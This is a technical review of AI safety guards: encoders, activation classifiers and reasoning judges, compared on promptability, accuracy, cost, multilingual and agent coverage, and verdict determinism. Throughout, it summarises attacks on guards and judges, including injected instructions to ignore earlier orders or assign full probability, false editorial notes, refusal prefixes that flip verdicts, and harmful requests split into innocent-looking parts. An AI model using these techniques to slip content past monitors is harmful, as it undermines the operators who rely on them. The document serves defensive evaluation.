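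Instructions can affect an encoder classifier indirectly, through the model it learns from. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *HarmAug-Guard*, the HarmAug-Guard encoder learned from a safety model at least 16 times its size. If an instruction in a training text had caused the larger model to give a wrong verdict, the encoder would have learned that verdict as correct. It might then misjudge texts with similar wording, but this is far short of a general ability to follow instructions. Encoders of this kind can also classify well. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that one with 395 million parameters matched a reasoning guard three times its size.

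### Reading the main model's activations

An activation classifier is a guard that computes a label from the main model's activations, which are the numbers the model already computes internally to process the customer's message. The formula is the same as for an encoder, except that the main model replaces Enc.

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, built a classifier for Llama 3.1 8B. Its input was the 4,096 numbers in the model's final layer just before the model would write the first word of its answer. A six-layer network with 13.9 million parameters then labeled the request as harmful or benign and its phrasing as direct or adversarial, giving four possible labels. The paper calls adversarial phrasing "injection", but its examples are mostly what this field calls jailbreaks. The classifier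 was right 94% of the time on the test set, although the paper's introduction gives 96.7%. A randomly chosen harmful prompt scored above a randomly chosen benign one 98% of the time.

The researchers then compared the network with the main model's own refusals and with Llama Guard 3, using 4,210 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and 400 from HarmBench. The network stopped nearly all direct harmful requests and let through nearly all direct benign ones. They report that it cut harmful responses by more than half, but it also blocked more of the harmless prompts phrased like attacks. All its training examples and most of the test prompts came from WildJailbreak, so the figures may overstate its performance.

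On its own, the small network passes all three tests. But its input comes from the main model, which is built to follow instructions and, in a deployed service, also reads the operator's standing instructions. Another experiment in the same paper indicates how strongly instructions affect the activations. Saglam and colleagues gave models the same questions with and without one sentence requesting step-by-step reasoning. In the deeper layers, a flat boundary could completely separate the two sets of activations, and did so more consistently than it separated scientific abstracts by subject. In a follow-up, adding a single vector to the activations made a model reason step by step without the sentence.

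So an instruction in the customer's message changes the activations that the guard classifies. The paper did not test whether an attacker could exploit this to get a benign label. The change could also help the defence, because a successful attack has to alter what the main model does, and the alteration may be visible in the activations even when the wording does not look suspicious. But the activations of harmful jailbreaks partly overlapped with those of harmless prompts phrased like attacks, and a classifier cannot reliably separate the two where they overlap.

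### Label names supplied at run time

Some encoders take the names of their labels as input along with the text, so an operator can add a category without retraining. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) presents a family of encoder guards, some of which work this way. GLiNER Guard, from Minko and colleagues, also takes a list of labels and comes in two designs, which differ in where they combine the labels with the text.

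The uni-encoder joins the labels and the text into one sequence and processes them together, with attention running in both directions. The label "unsafe" therefore gets a slightly different vector for each message, partly determined by the message. The bi-encoder processes labels and text separately, then compares the resulting vectors:

score for label k = similarity(Enc(text), Enc(label k))

An operator can compute the label vectors once and store them, so the customer's text affects only Enc(text). This is similar to a parameterised query, which protects a database by preventing user input from changing the query's structure. The text can still change the classification, because its vector is compared with the label vectors.

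Strictly speaking, neither design passes the policy test, because a label name is a very short piece of policy. The result of the training test is also unclear, since the makers trained the model to look for whatever the supplied labels describe. But only the operator's program writes the labels, so a customer cannot use them to give the guard a new task. That protection disappears if a service takes its labels from something outsiders can edit, such as category names on a web page. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) found that changing only the wording of a label can reverse a guard's verdict, so operators should protect the label list as carefully as the policy.

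Operators may also have less freedom to choose labels than they appear to. Minko and colleagues tested their models on two tasks unrelated to safety. On one, a set of banking questions with 77 possible intents, the bi-encoder was right 1% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the uni-encoder 8%. A larger version that kept more of its general training reached 59%. The compact versions accept new labels but mostly cannot apply them, so in practice they behave like fixed classifiers. Because they still return scores for a new category, an operator could easily assume they can apply it.

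### One permitted word

A decoder can also serve as a classifier if the service limits its output to one token. If the service compares only the scores for "safe" and "unsafe", the arithmetic that turns the vector h into a label is the same as in an encoder with two labels. The models differ in how they compute h. A decoder may compute it from a string that contains a policy, using weights trained to follow instructions.

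*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a guard of this type. It prompts a language model to answer whether retrieved data contains an injection, then compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". According to the paper, an injection in that data could also manipulate the guard, because the guard reads the data directly.

*Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily text can influence such an answer. Two general language models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, sorted 200 news articles into four topics, and the researchers read only the probabilities of the answer letters. They then added short texts that named a wrong topic, using five kinds of text in three positions. The added text moved Kimi-K3 to the wrong topic in 15% of attempts and Qwen3.8-Flash in 18%. The models had no instruction to disregard such text, although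 a careful operator would normally include one.

A second experiment used 200 new articles and a false editorial note about the topic. The note alone changed 27% of Kimi-K3's answers and 21% of Qwen3.8-Flash's. When the researchers added a sentence saying the wrong topic was certain and telling the model to assign it full probability, both rates rose to 100%.

Instructions in the added text also changed the models' confidence. Yao and colleagues varied the probability requested in that text. On the 39 articles where Qwen3.8-Flash gave the wrong topic at every setting, its median probability for that topic was 0.71 when the text requested 0.5 and 0.98 when it requested 1.0. Every output was a valid letter, so restricting the output to one token did not prevent this.

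A one-token decoder isn't necessarily promptable. *Prompt injection model*, a documentation page from the vendor Comet, describes a small language model that the company trained from scratch only to answer "true" or "false". If that training never rewarded following instructions and the model's input contains no policy, the model passes the same tests as an encoder. Whether a classifier is promptable depends more on its training and inputs than on whether it is an encoder or a decoder.

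| Design | Reads policy text at run time? | Closed list of outputs? | Trained to follow instructions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | No | Yes | No training | Non-promptable |
| Word-frequency classifier | No | Yes | No | Non-promptable |
| Encoder with fixed labels | No | Yes | No | Non-promptable |
| Activation classifier | The main model may | Yes | The main model is | Borderline |
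| Encoder with label names supplied at run time | Label names only | Yes, for each request | Trained to apply supplied labels | Promptable by whoever writes the labels |
| One-token decoder trained only to classify | Depends on the template | Yes | No | Non-promptable if the template has no policy |
| One-token decoder built on a chat model | Usually | Yes | Yes | Promptable |
| Guard that writes free text | Usually | No | Usually | Promptable |

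### Non-promptable does not mean robust

A classifier that passes the three tests will not follow instructions in the text it judges, but unfamiliar or altered wording can still cause it to misclassify that text.

Yao and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test of how encoders respond to embedded instructions. Besides the language models, they attacked a DeBERTa-v3 encoder that receives its label names at run time. For each topic, a program writes a sentence stating that the article is about that topic, and the encoder scores how well the article supports the sentence. The added texts made this encoder switch to the wrong topic in 30% of attempts, roughly twice the rate for the two language models.

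The details of that result suggest that much of the effect did not come from encoders following instructions. In the held-out half of the articles, each kind of text had at most 330 attempts. An order to ignore earlier instructions changed 116 answers, and a false editorial note changed 120. A bare hashtag naming the wrong topic, which gives no order, changed 46. An encoder that checks a text for support for the statement "this article is about world news" will find some in any text that makes that claim.

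The sentence demanding full probability gives a better comparison. It raised the language models' rates from 27% and 21% to 100%, but the encoder's only from 49% to 63%. But a sentence that only requested a confident answer, without naming a topic, raised the encoder's rate to 73%. The researchers did not try a neutral sentence of similar length, so it is unclear whether the encoder responded to the demand or just to the extra text.

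Developers who train a model to follow instructions can also train it to refuse some of them. In a further run, Yao and colleagues combined an order to ignore earlier instructions with a demand for full probability. This attack succeeded 4% of the time against Kimi-K3 and 14% of the time against Qwen3.8-Flash. These rates were probably low because the models' developers had trained them to resist such familiar wording. The attack succeeded 49% of the time against the encoder, which had not been trained to carry out the order and apparently had not been trained to resist it either.

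These attacks concerned news topics, and the encoder had label names that an attacker could echo. A safety encoder with fixed labels has no such names, and an injection detector is trained to treat embedded orders as suspicious, so either might do much better. Yao and colleagues did not test dedicated safety encoders, and published tests of this kind on them are hard to find. The claim that such encoders ignore embedded instructions therefore rests mainly on their design.

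Their sensitivity to wording is better documented. Mozilla.ai's page *PIGuard* describes an injection detector trained to reduce trigger-word bias, the tendency of such detectors to flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. In Mozilla.ai's measurements, it still blocked 8% of the harmless prompts in a test set built to provoke this error, and according to the page, some of that set may have been in the detector's training data.

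A fixed classifier also performs only the task its makers chose. On one set of injection attempts, Mozilla.ai found that PIGuard caught 96% and HarmAug-Guard caught 31%. Both are DeBERTa-v3 encoders with two labels, but HarmAug-Guard's makers trained it to detect harmful content and jailbreaks. It reached an F1 of 0.96 at that task on another test set. The pharmacy could not prompt HarmAug-Guard to detect injections too. It would have to retrain the classifier or run a second one.

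A non-promptable classifier also can't be repaired by rewriting a prompt. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) placed fixed text before or after answers without changing the answers themselves. Most of the eight judges they tested were barely affected, but a short refusal in front of a harmful answer made GPT-4o mini change about a fifth of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Telling the judge in its prompt to ignore tone made this error roughly ten times rarer. A similar weakness in a fixed classifier would remain until its makers had retrained and retested it.

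## How accurate are fixed classifiers compared with guards that reason?

On the standard test sets, which mostly contain single requests and single answers, small encoders score about as well as reasoning guards several times their size. They also catch more harm when the operator can tolerate few false alarms. Some larger models do better on long conversations, less common languages and agents' actions, although training data seems to explain much of that advantage. The cause of a difference in scores is often unclear, because a typical encoder is smaller than a typical reasoning guard, writes no reasoning and was trained on different examples.

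### Removing the reasoning

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, a preprint by Dongbin Na, isolates the effect of reasoning by training the same model with and without it. Na used the public training data of GuardReasoner, a family of reasoning guards. The data contains 127,465 conversations, each with a written chain of reasoning and labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the answer complies and whether the answer is harmful. Na trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B to write the reasoning and then the labels, and another to write only the labels, using the same data, optimizer and schedule. Na also trained LeanGuard, a ModernBERT-large encoder that picks the labels directly.

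The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over three tasks that together use 13 test sets.

| Guard | Parameters | With written reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (decoder) | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base (encoder and decoder combined) | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard (encoder) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |
| GuardReasoner-1B, as released | 1.24 billion | 82.05 | – |
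| GuardReasoner-3B, as released | 3 billion | 82.50 | – |

The two versions of Llama differ by 0.07 points, well within the variation between repeated training runs, so reasoning made no measurable difference. T5 scored seven points lower with reasoning, but Na gives that result less weight because T5's errors may have compounded as it generated longer text. LeanGuard beat GuardReasoner-1B by 0.85 points and did at least as well on 9 of the 13 test sets. This comparison is less controlled because LeanGuard's encoder also had newer pretraining. Na therefore claims only that an encoder is good enough for this task.

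Na's explanation is that the guard reaches its verdict before it writes the reasoning. When Na resampled the reasoning and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. This is weaker evidence than the Llama comparison, because reasoning that reliably led to the right answer would also produce a stable verdict. Na also trained a probe on the model's internal vectors. The probe's average confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict, though its estimates for individual texts could still have changed.

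*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that reasoning does change verdicts in some models. In one test, a Llama 8B model without reasoning wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 others. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GuardReasoner's data, and the resulting model was 80.6% accurate with reasoning and 76.9% accurate without it.

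The version without reasoning was less accurate but better at ranking texts. It scored a random harmful text above a random harmless one 88% of the time, compared with 86% for the version with reasoning. Much of its lower accuracy may therefore come from the default threshold of 0.5, which an operator can change.

Both studies tested guards on data similar to their training data. GuardReasoner's training data comes from four public collections, which also supplied six of Na's 13 test sets. Na's reasoning guards were also small, so the results do not cover much larger models that reason at length. Na concedes that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, and expects it to help with policies that take several steps to apply. Na adds that a written explanation may be useful enough to an auditor to justify generating it, even if it never changes a verdict.

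A second task in *Reasoning's Razor* supports Na's expectation. Models had to check whether an answer followed from the documents supplied with it. On questions about company finances, QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, was right 89.5% of the time with reasoning and 60.2% without. A guard comparing an answer with the pharmacy's product leaflets would face a similar task. Most harm benchmarks do not require that kind of checking.

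For a fixed classifier, it also matters how much data retraining takes and how clean the labels must be. LeanGuard still scored 81.43 with a quarter of the training data. It scored 80.56 when Na randomly corrupted 30% of the labels. Na did not run the same test on a reasoning guard, so this does not show that encoders tolerate bad labels better.

### When false alarms must be rare

Since most real traffic is harmless, Na, Chegini and colleagues also raised each guard's threshold until it blocked at most 1% of harmless texts, then measured the share of harmful texts it still caught. LeanGuard caught 44.8% and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

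Chegini and colleagues found a similar gap within a single model. Their fine-tuned Llama caught 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. The gap narrowed at a 5% false-positive rate, where the model caught 62.6% without reasoning and 46.0% with it. A decoder without reasoning came close to LeanGuard's figure, so most of the encoder's advantage probably comes from leaving out the reasoning. A generative guard that answers in one word could give an operator much of that benefit, but it may still be promptable.

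The likely cause is overconfidence. In both studies, the guard's score is the probability it assigns to the verdict word meaning "harmful", and reasoning pushes that probability towards 0 or 1. In an example from Chegini and colleagues, the model rated a harmless request from a public chatbot 9% likely to be unsafe before reasoning and 99% after. To let such requests through, an operator has to set the threshold above 99%, which also lets through many harmful requests. Without reasoning, mistaken verdicts tended to get middling scores, so a threshold can separate them from the confident correct ones.

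The two studies share training data and most of their test sets, so they are not fully independent confirmations. But Chegini and colleagues found the same pattern in general reasoning models they had not fine-tuned. At the 1% limit, QwQ-32B caught 31.7% of harmful texts with reasoning off and 8.1% with it on. K2-Think caught 39.8% with reasoning off and 16.1% with it on.

Two methods recovered some of the lost recall. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on one test set from 21.5% to 40.1%, though the version without reasoning still did better overall. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning recovered most of the lost recall in several models, but it requires running the guard twice. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number worked badly, because on several test sets no threshold met the 1% limit and still caught anything.

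Fixed classifiers also missed many harmful requests in these tests. The guard in the earlier worked example caught 900 of 1,000 harmful requests a day. At the same number of false alarms, it would have caught 448 with LeanGuard's recall and 101 with the reasoning guard's. Ordinary traffic may be easier than these test sets, some of which contain harmless texts chosen to look alarming. On ToxicChat's real traffic, the fine-tuned Llama caught 63.0% without reasoning and 27.3% with it.

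### Encoders against judges under attack

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders with a wider range of judges, on answers that models gave under attack. The researchers, all at PricewaterhouseCoopers, ran 9,968 prompts from 14 collections through 16 language models. They used direct requests and three kinds of multi-turn attack, which produced 563,216 prompt-answer pairs. Seven judges voted on whether each answer was harmful, and the majority vote became the training label for two encoders, Ettin-150M and Ettin-400M.

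For the final test, the researchers ran 1,400 prompts from two other benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate, through four recent models, which gave 42,899 held-out items. The table compares the encoders with five of the judges. The first three judges are named after the benchmarks whose judging methods they follow.

| Judge or encoder | F1 | Precision | Recall | Share of items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
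| AILuminate, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.767 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 5.1% |
| SorryBench, run on GPT-4o mini | 0.706 | 0.585 | 0.888 | 7.3% |
| JailbreakBench, run on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.615 | 0.781 | 0.507 | 3.1% |
| Ettin-150M | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.578 | 4.8% |
| Ettin-400M | 0.449 | 0.304 | 0.854 | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 0.440 | 0.342 | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a general judging prompt | 0.319 | 0.190 | 0.994 | 25.1% |

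The smaller encoder beat four of the seven judges that had supplied its training labels. It also beat Llama Guard 4, which has 80 times as many parameters. Three prompted judges beat both encoders. The best of these judges had an advantage because it follows the judging method of the benchmark that supplied 1,200 of the 1,400 prompts.

The held-out labels are a more serious problem. According to the paper, they come from the two benchmarks and describe the prompt, but the judges and encoders were assessing the answer. If a model refused a harmful request, the label would still be "harmful", and a judge that correctly called the refusal safe would be scored as missing a harmful item. The published precision, recall and flagging rates don't quite fit this account either, because they imply that only about 4.8% of the items were labelled "harmful". That is surprisingly few if the labels describe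 prompts from benchmarks built to elicit harm. Without knowing how the labels were produced, readers can't put much weight on the exact ranking.

Jeon and colleagues also report results on a subset where the judges largely agreed. The main text gives F1 scores of 0.800 for Ettin-150M and 0.894 for Ettin-400M. The appendix lists two versions of each encoder, apparently trained with and without contested labels, with F1 scores of 0.800 and 0.853 for Ettin-150M and 0.851 and 0.900 for Ettin-400M. The 0.894 does not appear there as an F1 score.

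The researchers attribute the improvement to cleaner labels and conclude that noisy annotation limited the encoders more than their architecture did. But selecting items on which judges agree also removes the hard cases. On the same subset, where most of the judges have perfect precision by construction, the general Claude judge rose from 0.319 to 0.999. An improvement that large reflects how the researchers chose the items more than how well any guard performs.

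### Requests split into harmless-looking parts

One of the attacks in *Do Encoders Suffice?* breaks a harmful request into four questions that each look innocent, then has the model combine its answers. The encoders received only the last question and answer. Someone planning to misuse a medicine could ask the pharmacy's assistant about the medicine's dose, interactions and side effects in separate messages that an ordinary customer might send.

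On these attacks, Ettin-150M missed 50.6% of the harmful items, compared with 30.5% when the request came in a single message. Ettin-400M missed 11.6% on these attacks and 13.2% on single messages. The researchers conclude that a larger encoder copes better with distributed harm. But Ettin-400M also flagged nearly three times as many items overall as Ettin-150M, which would lower its miss rate on any kind of attack. Across all thresholds, it separated harmful from harmless items slightly less well than the smaller encoder. Its 11.6% miss rate therefore seems to come more from a stricter threshold than from better understanding.

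Language model judges' miss rates on split requests varied just as widely. The SorryBench judge missed 14.8%, the JailbreakBench judge 57.3% and Llama Guard 4 67.1%. The general Claude judge missed none, but it flagged a quarter of all items. The seven judges also agreed little on split requests in the training data, scoring 0.095 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is unanimity, compared with 0.232 on the training data as a whole.

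### Are judges a sound yardstick?

An encoder that learns from judges' votes can learn their mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels. The researchers attacked four open-weight models using 100 harmful requests and five methods, then used an automatic judge called StrongREJECT to flag harmful answers. People labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers and found only 1,437, or 22%, to be harmful.

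The four judges were language models fine-tuned for safety work, including Llama Guard 3. Their average accuracy on a balanced selection of the answers was below 60%, where guessing would give 50%, and changing the threshold helped little. The result does not show that judges are this inaccurate in general, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and these judges are older than the prompted ones that did best for Jeon and colleagues.

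For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. When all the other judges misclassified an answer, the remaining judge's accuracy could be as low as 17%, far below its usual rate. This undermines the majority vote that Jeon and colleagues used for training. It undermines their high-agreement filter even more, because that filter would keep the errors that all the judges shared.

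*A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test an encoder, so it is not evidence that fixed classifiers are more accurate. But it weakens any claim that a guard is accurate because it agrees with an automatic judge. To measure a guard's error rate, an operator needs people to label some of the service's own traffic, including a sample of the items that no automatic judge flagged.

### Latency and cost

Speed is the least disputed advantage of encoders. Jeon and colleagues timed both encoders and Llama Guard 4 on the same machine, which had eight graphics processors. They report a median latency of 3.6 milliseconds for Ettin-150M and 718 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4, with eight conversations in a batch.

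Those figures are probably batch times divided by eight. At the reported throughput, the encoder takes about 33 milliseconds to process a batch of eight and Llama Guard 4 takes about six seconds, and every customer in the batch waits that long. The times for single conversations are easier to interpret: 15.7 milliseconds for Ettin-150M, 19.7 for Ettin-400M and 917 for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 therefore takes about 58 times as long as Ettin-150M. Minko and colleagues found a ratio of roughly 40 to 1 between WildGuard and their encoder.

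The machine cost $22.03 an hour. At the throughput for batches of eight, screening a million conversations would cost about $25 with Ettin-150M and $4,700 with Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 would take almost nine days to do this on one machine, so a service with a million requests a day would need nine machines. The processors were an old model, and newer hardware and better serving software would lower both costs and could change the ratio.

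Na calculated the claimed hundredfold saving in computation over a reasoning guard from a formula and did not time it. The formula multiplies the number of generated tokens by the ratio of the models' sizes, and assumes each new token requires a full pass over the input. Serving software normally stores and reuses the work done on earlier tokens, so the saving should be smaller. Delay is still a real drawback of reasoning guards, because generating 100 tokens one at a time takes 100 steps, while an encoder needs a single pass.

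### Long conversations, other languages and agents

*GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its encoder is competitive with generative guards 23 to 90 times larger. Minko and colleagues make a similar claim for their encoder, but write that large generative guards are still better at judging answers, working across languages, and handling ambiguous cases that depend on a long context. They recommend passing such cases to a larger model.

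Public comparisons rarely cover multi-turn conversations or tool calls. Artificial Analysis scored guards on 7,232 single prompts, without model responses, and called for future tests to cover both. In the tests that do, some larger or generative guards score higher, but there are many exceptions.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured how often three guards scored a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, using conversations written by people. Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a small generative guard, did so 99.7% of the time. The rate was 91.9% for CRA-Net, a classifier trained only on synthetic conversations, and 69.5% for Llama Guard 3-1B, another generative guard. Neither size nor the ability to generate text explains this order.

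*TRACE* (2026) gives more direct support for reasoning. It has a model reason about how a conversation has developed before responding. This method had the lowest attack success rate on six of seven multi-turn attacks, including when compared with other methods that used reasoning, and it did not make the model refuse more harmless requests. But *TRACE* seems to train the model that answers the user, so the result may not carry over to a separate guard.

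Model size appears to matter more for languages. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), Nemotron 3 Nano 4B changed 10.8% of its verdicts in Swahili and 11.1% in Amharic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B remained stable in every language group. Average recall across five small general-purpose models used as guards fell by only about one percentage point, so many of the changed verdicts must have cancelled out. These small guards are decoders, and an encoder trained mainly on English could do worse or better.

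*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of safety policies for African languages, found that every family of guards did best in English. Even in English, guards with a fixed English policy, such as Llama Guard 3-8B, trailed those that take the benchmark's policies as input, such as an 8B Qwen model (F1 of 98.56) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B (97.26). Part of that gap comes from the test itself, which judges fixed-policy guards on rules they were never given.

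An agent can cause harm through a sequence of actions that each look ordinary. *AgentHazard* (2026) split harmful computer tasks into steps and gave guards the written instructions before anything ran. No guard flagged more than 5% of the first steps. When shown all the steps, the best guard, Llama Guard 3-8B, flagged 27% of the tasks. Qwen3Guard flagged between 15% and 17% at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the researchers attributed its low rate to its training data rather than its capacity. All of these guards are generative, so switching from an encoder to one of them would not have solved the problem.

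*AgentDoG* (2026) reports that general-purpose models do better than existing guards on records of agents' actions. ShieldGemma, Google's generative guard, caught fewer than 10% of the unsafe records. The researchers suggest the gap exists because general-purpose models follow the task definition more closely and the guards had never trained on such records. A 4B guard that they trained on these records reached an F1 of 92.7 on one benchmark, compared with 91.8 for GPT-5.2 and 95.3 for Gemini 3 Flash.

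*ToolSafe* (2026) compared a guard trained to check individual tool calls with AGrail, a system in which language models write and apply safety checklists. AGrail deliberated more but was substantially less accurate, and it took about eight times as long per check. Its makers designed it for narrower settings, so the general test may have put it at a disadvantage.

In the agent studies, suitable training data improved guards more than size or reasoning did. A fixed classifier could in principle learn from the same records, if it can read long ones in full. Testing whether it would match a generative guard would require training both on identical agent records, as Na did with single exchanges.

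## What does it take for the same request always to get the same verdict?

Whether a guard always gives the same request the same verdict depends on the software and hardware as well as the model. "Deterministic" can refer to any of five guarantees, and an operator has to ensure each one separately.

| Guarantee | What could otherwise change the verdict | How an operator can get it |
|---|---|---|
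| No random sampling | A random choice among likely tokens | Use temperature 0 or read the label scores directly |
| Same result on a repeated run | Additions that happen in a new order on each run | Standard software mostly provides this |
| Batch invariance | The number of other requests processed at the same time | Use special software or process requests one at a time |
| Same result on other machines | A different processor, number of processors or software library | Keep the hardware and software the same |
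| Frozen version | An update to the model, its prompt or its threshold | Fix the version of every part |

A guard can be relied on to give the same request the same verdict only if its version is frozen and it does no uncontrolled sampling. Fixed classifiers never sample. Freezing the version is simple on the operator's own machines but harder with a rented judge, which the vendor can update or withdraw. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed the version of every system they compared so that a vendor's update could not change their results midway.

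Identical results across machines matter if the operator runs mixed hardware or an outside auditor wants to reproduce a score exactly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the version or number of GPUs can significantly change a language model's answers. Batch invariance is the easiest guarantee to overlook because neither the request nor the settings show when it is missing.

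### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, where it makes no random choices. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 answers gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

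The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

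The usual operations in a language model do not depend on which core of a graphics processor finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the common explanation that unpredictable finishing times change the order in these models. When the company repeatedly multiplied the same two matrices on a graphics processor, the result was identical every time.

A server processes requests together in batches, and the batch size varies with how busy the service is, which a customer can neither see nor control. A large batch has enough work for each core to handle a complete sum, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results. Grouping the numbers differently changes the rounding.

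### A score close to the threshold

Suppose the pharmacy's guard gives a customer's question a score of 0.4999 on a quiet evening and gives the same question 0.5001 at noon. With a threshold of 0.5, she gets an answer in the evening and a refusal at noon. The two scores differ by only 0.0008 before the classifier converts them into probabilities. Many services run models in bf16, a compact number format that has no values between 1 and about 1.008, so one rounding step can be about ten times larger than the difference that changed her verdict.

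A shift of size δ can change a verdict only if the score s lies within δ of the threshold t:

|s − t| ≤ δ

The share of verdicts that can change therefore cannot exceed the share of requests that score in that band. If δ is 0.001 and 500 of a million daily requests score between 0.499 and 0.501, at most 500 verdicts a day can change. Rounding scores to two decimal places would not help, since it would only move the boundary to 0.505. Setting the threshold where few scores fall would help, if such a threshold gives error rates close to the desired ones.

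An encoder that processes requests in batches has the same problem. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers on tasks such as sorting news by topic. They varied how they ran each classifier while keeping its weights and the text fixed. Repeating a request under identical conditions reproduced the scores exactly. Changing the batch size never changed a label in 32-bit arithmetic, but in the less precise bf16 it changed some, mostly where the top two labels were almost tied. The largest shift in probability was 57 percentage points, so an operator should measure δ rather than assume it is tiny.

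Other requests can also affect a verdict through padding, the blank tokens that software adds to make all the texts in a batch equally long. The classifiers built on GPT-2 had padding in front of the text and counted each word's position from the start of the padding. Longer padding therefore changed every word's position number and about one label in five. The classifiers built on BERT had padding at the end, and their labels stayed the same. Labels also stayed the same with two newer pretrained models, Qwen3 and ModernBERT. LeanGuard's encoder belongs to the ModernBERT family.

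Kasa and colleagues trained their 180 classifiers from scratch on ordinary topics, so the rates may differ for safety encoders. Still, the results suggest that developers can stabilise a fixed classifier with little overhead by using 32-bit arithmetic and a fixed padded length, and by processing requests one at a time if exact scores matter. This loses the efficiency of batching, but Ettin-150M needed only about 16 milliseconds for a single conversation in timings by Jeon and colleagues. A rule list avoids the problem entirely because it compares characters instead of adding rounded numbers.

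### The cost of batch invariance

Larger guards would waste much of the hardware if they processed requests one at a time. The alternative is to use batch-invariant kernels. Kernels are the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor, and batch-invariant ones always add numbers in the same order, even if that leaves some cores idle. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers in Thinking Machines Lab's test were identical.

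The company also timed 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model running on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The standard version took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard one. The company had put little effort into optimising its kernels, so later versions may be faster. Each request produced about 100 tokens, so the test does not directly measure the slowdown for a guard that writes a single word.

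LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another serving program, builds on the same kernels. Operators can now turn on batch invariance in vLLM with one setting. The feature is still in beta and may cause a slowdown, according to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, which gives no figure. The page's list of verified models includes gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which researchers have used as judges, but no dedicated guards or encoder classifiers.

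Operators therefore need to test their own guard rather than rely on the setting alone. In *Batch-invariance*, a short student report, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's initial version and found that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant, though the software has changed since then.

A quick test can also make an unstable guard look stable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) ran a small Qwen model with different text lengths and batch sizes, and checked whether the gap between its leading choices changed. At 512 tokens, the gap stayed the same at every batch size tested. At 384 tokens, it changed in about 54% of steps with batches of 8 or 16 and in none with batches of 32. An engineer who tested only at 512 tokens would miss the instability, so a test has to cover the lengths and batch sizes that occur in real traffic.

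### How often safety results change

The most detailed measurements concern refusals by main models, which may be more or less stable than guards' verdicts. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports tests of the same prompts at different batch sizes, always at temperature 0. In the initial study of three small models, automatic scoring suggested that 0.51% of the safety results changed. Kadadekar manually reviewed 63 candidates and found only 17 genuine changes. The others were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a new decision. The review reduced the estimated rate to about 0.16%, or roughly one result in 600, although there was only one reviewer.

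To test the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which the automatic score had changed before. Labels changed again in 22 cases with standard vLLM and in none with batch-invariant kernels. These cases were unusually unstable, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often labels change in normal use. But the contrast is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the changes on that hardware and software.

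The rate also varied between models, from zero to 2.4% in a larger, automatically scored study of 15 models. Models whose wording changed more often with batch size also changed their refusals more often, so an operator could use unstable wording as an early warning.

Random sampling has a larger effect. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got different results (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) in different runs. At temperature 0, where the seed should not matter, the results still changed for 5–12% of requests.

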